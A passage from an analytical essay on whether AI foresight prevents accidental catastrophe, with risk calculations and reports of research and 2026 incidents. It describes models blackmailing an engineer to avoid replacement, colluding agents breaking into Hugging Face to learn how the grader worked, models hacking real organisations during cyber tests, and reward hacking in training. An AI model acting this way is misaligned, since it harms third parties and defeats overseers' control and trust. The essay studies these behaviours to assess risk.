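With a present value of 100 and a gain of 1, the limit is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. For a 1 per cent improvement, an AI concerned only with its own goal would therefore accept a risk to the whole world about 3,000 times the three in a million that Ellsberg mentions.

An AI that gambled like this repeatedly could be making a good decision each time and still be likely to end in disaster. If it ran 100 experiments, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 1 per cent gain, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

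1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 per cent

The AI would accept every one of them, because its expected total rises from 100 units to about 164.

A patient AI might take far less risk, because it could study the problem first. By Christiano's reasoning in the previous section, a month's delay would reduce what it could gain by about one part in 60 billion. It should therefore spend another month on research whenever that would reduce the risk to itself by more than about one in 60 billion. That would make it far more careful than any human laboratory. A rival would change this calculation too. In the earlier example of two competing AIs, an AI that expects its rival to expand gets 20 units by holding back and 50 by expanding. It would accept up to a 60 per cent chance that expanding destroys it, since 0.4 × 50 = 20.

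All this assumes that the danger threatens the AI too. A black hole would destroy computers as well as people, but unbreathable air or a new disease would not. When only people would die and the AI no longer needs them, it has only their value to it to lose:

p < gain ÷ value placed on human survival

The table shows the limit for the same gain of 1 unit.

| Value the AI places on human survival | Highest risk of extinction it would accept |
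|---|---|
| 100 units | 1% |
| 10 units | 10% |
| 2 units | 50% |
| 0.5 units | No limit |
| 0 units | No limit |

In the last two rows, the AI would go ahead even if it were certain that everyone would die. An indifferent AI would therefore accept any risk to people there and, like the pi machine choosing a cooling system, would have no reason to find out what the risk is. So unforeseen extinction is most plausible from dangers that machines would survive. If the danger would also destroy the AI, its concern for itself gives people some protection, at least until it has built a copy of itself on another planet.

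Such decisions will have to rely on rough numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, argues that having only rough numbers doesn't justify ignoring a danger. The engineers who warned against launching the shuttle had no large statistical trials either. The essay's rule is that the worse the possible disaster, the lower the probability that should make us act. One might object that this rule could prohibit almost anything if someone claims a large enough disaster. The essay answers that the probabilities people quote for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair reply about AI as a whole, but it doesn't help with a single experiment whose risk could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion.

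### Powerful systems with weaker foresight

A system could acquire the power to do great harm well before it became good at predicting the results. People have been in that position since at least 1945. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in Noema that accidental mass death is more likely with flawed and less intelligent AI. They point out that the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is extremely simple. It sets off its bombs automatically in circumstances that someone has recorded on a tape, so it could kill a vast number of people without predicting anything.

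They also mention a much older example from the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants spread across the land and changed the atmosphere. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated about three-quarters of all species, many of which were probably more intelligent than plants. An organism can make the world unlivable for others without foresight or even a brain.

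Richards and colleagues nevertheless consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, partly because of a version of the foresight argument. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and they expect that a superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve us. That is plausible while the dependence lasts, but it protects us only if the AI understands its own situation. A less capable system might depend on people just as much and fail to see that its actions would kill them. Richards and colleagues also expect people to have many chances to intervene before the whole economy runs without human labour. Those chances would help more against a slow build-up of factories than against a single experiment that goes wrong.

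For the reasons given in the RAND study, most accidents caused by such systems would probably leave some people alive, unless the disaster spread on its own or altered the whole atmosphere. Greenblatt lists AI error among the possible causes of death in a takeover.

An AI might also make a mistake while altering itself. Suppose a system well short of superintelligence really cares about people and redesigns itself to become more capable. It has a reason to pass on its goals unchanged, since they are more likely to be achieved if the new version shares them. But to do so, it has to predict how a more intelligent mind will behave, which is the same problem its developers faced when they built it. It could test the new version first, but a version that no longer cared about people might behave well in the tests for the same reasons as the pleasure machine.

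Small risks would add up over many redesigns. If each one had a 2 per cent chance of losing the concern for people, and no later version restored it, the chance of losing it at some point in 20 redesigns would be

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent

These figures are invented, and a careful system might do much better. It could change one part of itself at a time and keep its older versions running to check the newer ones, although the older versions might eventually be too limited to understand the newer ones.

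If the concern for people did disappear, the final version might be a superintelligence with excellent foresight and no reason to spare anyone. If it then took the farmland for its computers, it would know that people would die as a side effect. The deaths would still be an accident on the part of the earlier version, which would have been trying to build a successor that cared about people and would not have foreseen this result.

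## What AI agents of 2025 and 2026 show

No AI system in 2026 is a superintelligence, so the behavior of today's models can't settle how one would act. But the foresight argument relies on two general claims about intelligence that researchers can check on existing systems. The first is that more capable minds make fewer blind errors (harms they didn't predict). The second is that a mind that foresees a serious harm avoids it unless the harm is its goal. If a current model writes that an action is wrong and then takes it for some other purpose, foresight was not enough to stop it, and a defender of step 4 has to explain why more foresight would be enough to prevent such actions.

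### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30, and comparing the results. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the error comes from bias, as it would if the model were steadily pursuing the wrong goal. If the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, the error comes from variance. The two add up to the whole error:

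error = bias² + variance

The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose three models each advise twice on the dose of a drug, and the right dose is 100 milligrams.

| Model | Doses advised (mg) | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 120, 120 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 80, 120 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
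| Mixed | 110, 130 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The erratic model is right on average, but it never advises the right dose.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' failures became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This isn't only because harder questions take more reasoning. When the researchers divided the attempts at each science question or software repair into a shorter and a longer half, the longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about as successful. On one question about disconnecting the model, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

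Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, although the trend is noisy. The team also trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, which is a very simple way of pursuing a goal. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

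Hägele and colleagues therefore expect AI to sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but to be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, an AI that had to hunt down the last survivors would be less of a danger, because it might not keep to the plan. The greater concern would be a dangerous experiment, where a single erratic step could cause a disaster.

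The results don't show that more capable models make more random errors, because incoherence is only the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 80 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has a bias² of 8 and a variance of 12. Incoherence rises from 20 to 60 per cent, even though total error falls from 100 to 20 and variance falls from 20 to 12.

An error can also be unforeseen without being random. The designers of Castle Bravo would have left lithium-7 out of their calculation however often they repeated it, so their error was a bias, but they still didn't foresee it. A machine that builds factories on every farm would also show a large bias by its makers' standards, although it would have made no error by its own standards.

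Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their work. Their main tasks had right answers, and they believe the training goals matched what people wanted. They worry that where training goals differ from what people want, this mismatch would come to cause most of the remaining errors, because other kinds of error shrink as models improve. Such a model would reliably do the wrong thing, much like the pleasure machine.

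Larger reasoning budgets made most models slightly more consistent. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, so an average of 32 had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single attempt. But averaging requires a model to start again each time, and an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its first attempt.

### Models that saw the harm in an experiment

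Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, so researchers can partly see what a model expected. The record is incomplete, because factors that a model never writes down can also influence its actions. Still, a model that mentions a harm in its reasoning has evidently noticed it.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. The companies gave the models only harmless business goals and let them send emails on their own and read sensitive information. The researchers then either told a model that an updated version would replace it or changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's goal.

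Willison's post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the best-known scenario from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In it, Claude Opus 4 could read emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and that the engineer replacing it was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead with the replacement. The highlights in beSpacific's repost, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, say that models from every developer turned against their companies in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

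*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a version of Anthropic's account that lists blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to death. This version attributes them to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than to confusion or error.

In the blackmail case, the harm was a means, since a threat works only if it frightens someone. By the counterfactual test, Claude Opus 4 intended to frighten the engineer, because it would have had no reason to write to him if the threat would not frighten him. This is consistent with the stronger conclusion, but nobody had given the model a malicious goal. Its intention to do harm came from a harmless job and an obstacle to that job, as the pi machine's would.

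The scenarios were contrived. The researchers left the models no harmless way to succeed, and putting an email about an affair next to one about a shutdown strongly suggests blackmail. A language model trained on thousands of thrillers may have continued a familiar story, or inferred that no real person would be hurt. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often models would behave like this in an ordinary office, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it wrote its account. But step 4 is about this kind of conflict, because a machine that could always reach its goal without hurting anyone would never need the restraint that the foresight argument expects of it.

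### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real platform, Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets. Each agent had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the agents could hack. It reported in August that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

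OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, who made the estimates of deaths in a takeover, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

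Early reports made the break-in sound like an unwitting mistake. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's findings contradict the first statement but not the second. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

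The agents wanted to pass the test, but many had already worked out the hidden text by a route that the test did not allow, and they expected the marking program to detect this and fail them. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the marking program, and 89 also wanted solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts.

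The agents therefore broke into Hugging Face's systems on purpose, as a means to a better score. The harm to the company was a side effect that they foresaw, at least in outline. Their plan didn't require Hugging Face to lose anything, and being given the information would have served their purpose just as well. The reasoning that METR quotes shows that agents knew they had no permission and sometimes doubted that the attack was ethical, but not that they had worked out how the break-in would affect the people who had to deal with it.

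OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended and as a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests. That is accurate if it means OpenAI didn't intend them. In its summary of the report, OpenAI also calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, which better describes what went wrong with the agents.

### What the agents failed to foresee

The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found the hidden text. According to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of capable agents shared a false belief about the marking program, partly because they had read a research paper on the test and assumed that OpenAI followed it. They knew that the attack was not allowed, but they didn't know that it was useless. With better foresight, they might have decided against it for that reason,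 rather than out of concern for Hugging Face.

The agents made other poor forecasts. Their computers occasionally reset, and some agents hoped to exploit this. One noticed the interval between two waves of resets, predicted a third after the same interval and persuaded others to hurry. The third wave came much later than predicted. Another agent volunteered for an experiment that might cause a reset, and its record ends immediately afterwards.

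An accident before the attack resembles industrial growth on a tiny scale. On 4 July, agents used one of OpenAI's shared internal services so heavily that it broke down. They relied on this service themselves, so presumably none of them wanted or expected the breakdown.

Yet the agents misbehaved too consistently to be a "hot mess", Hägele and colleagues' term for an AI whose failures are mostly random. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. If we treat the agents as repeated attempts by nearly the same model, most of their misbehaviour was bias (consistent error) rather than variance (random error). The comparison is rough, because the agents had different tasks and persuaded one another, whereas Hägele and colleagues ran each attempt separately. In their experiments,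 longer reasoning made failures more random, but OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked on its task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and eventually join the others.

### Whose losses counted

Some agents were careful about risks to their own goals. One considered experimenting on the program that marked its work, but decided against it after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining the agent's own result.

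Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help fellow agents. METR found that they often described this as altruism. The agents could give weight to someone else's success, but they seldom gave enough weight to Hugging Face's interests to stay out of its systems.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its unauthorised access. A third found that it could email a researcher to ask for data and suggested this to the other agents. One of them vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the agent that had suggested it obeyed.

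So ethical objections could influence what the agents did, but METR concluded that they rarely made a material difference. It found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the misconduct, but none of these agents tried to do either. One reason was that reporting was not their task.

OpenAI's account of the training suggests why foresight had so little effect. In one exercise, a model had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found an unauthorised way to see it, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that various kinds of cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during the training that contributed to the incident. A model that learns this way has a misspecified goal, and knowing what its makers intended won't necessarily lead it to pursue that instead.

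In the same report's most encouraging result, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. Those instructions presumably changed how the model acted on its predictions, rather than making it a hundred times better at predicting harm. This is what we would expect if foresight and restraint are separate. OpenAI considers the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and encouragement from other agents.

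METR's evidence has weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. The investigators found that the model was unreliable and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so it may have made their reasoning look better than it was. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR stated that, except where the report says so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. These problems make the counts of motives uncertain, but they have less effect on the direct quotations, in which agents recognise that they are breaking the rules.

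### Mistaking the real world for a test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were looking for a hidden piece of text in a simulated network. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

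| Model | What its reasoning shows | Harm to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took a real company for the fictional target, realised that the company was real and carried on | Unforeseen at first, then foreseen |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It saw that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Unforeseen |
| An internal research model | It took a real company for part of the test, realised its mistake and stopped | Unforeseen |

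These incidents fit the foresight argument better than the Hugging Face incident does. All three models started from a false premise, and the research model stopped once it had correct information. Anthropic argues that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and reports no sign that any of the models was pursuing its own goal.

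Claude Opus 4.7 is the exception. It attacked the same company in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says the model went on because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, though its detailed account gives this explanation for only two of the four runs. Even in those two, the model knew that its actions had effects outside the test and was mistaken only about whether it had permission.

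Claude Mythos 5 correctly predicted the problem with its plan, but then decided that the prediction didn't apply. It planned to publish harmful code, and noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the systems' date was 2026, and never reconsidered. The code ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not known existed, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems.

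The model didn't foresee the harm when it acted, but it had earlier described the danger and then accepted weak evidence that the danger wasn't real. This came close to the deliberate ignorance that courts sometimes treat as knowledge, unlike the innocent mistake behind the surprise at Castle Bravo. If training rewards a model for finishing its task, it may also reward beliefs that let the model finish. One run can't show that this happened here. If it did, greater intelligence might make the problem worse, because a more capable model could find better arguments for those beliefs.

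Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The break-in at Hugging Face is another reason for caution, because a highly capable research model carried out most of it. A model's behavior may depend more on how a company trains and instructs it than on how capable it is.

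Even the model that stopped had scanned about 9,000 potential targets and broken into one company's application before it realised that the company was real. Anthropic could still notify the organisations it was able to reach and help them repair the damage. If the model's first action had released a lethal gas or a new disease, stopping as soon as it understood might not have saved anyone.
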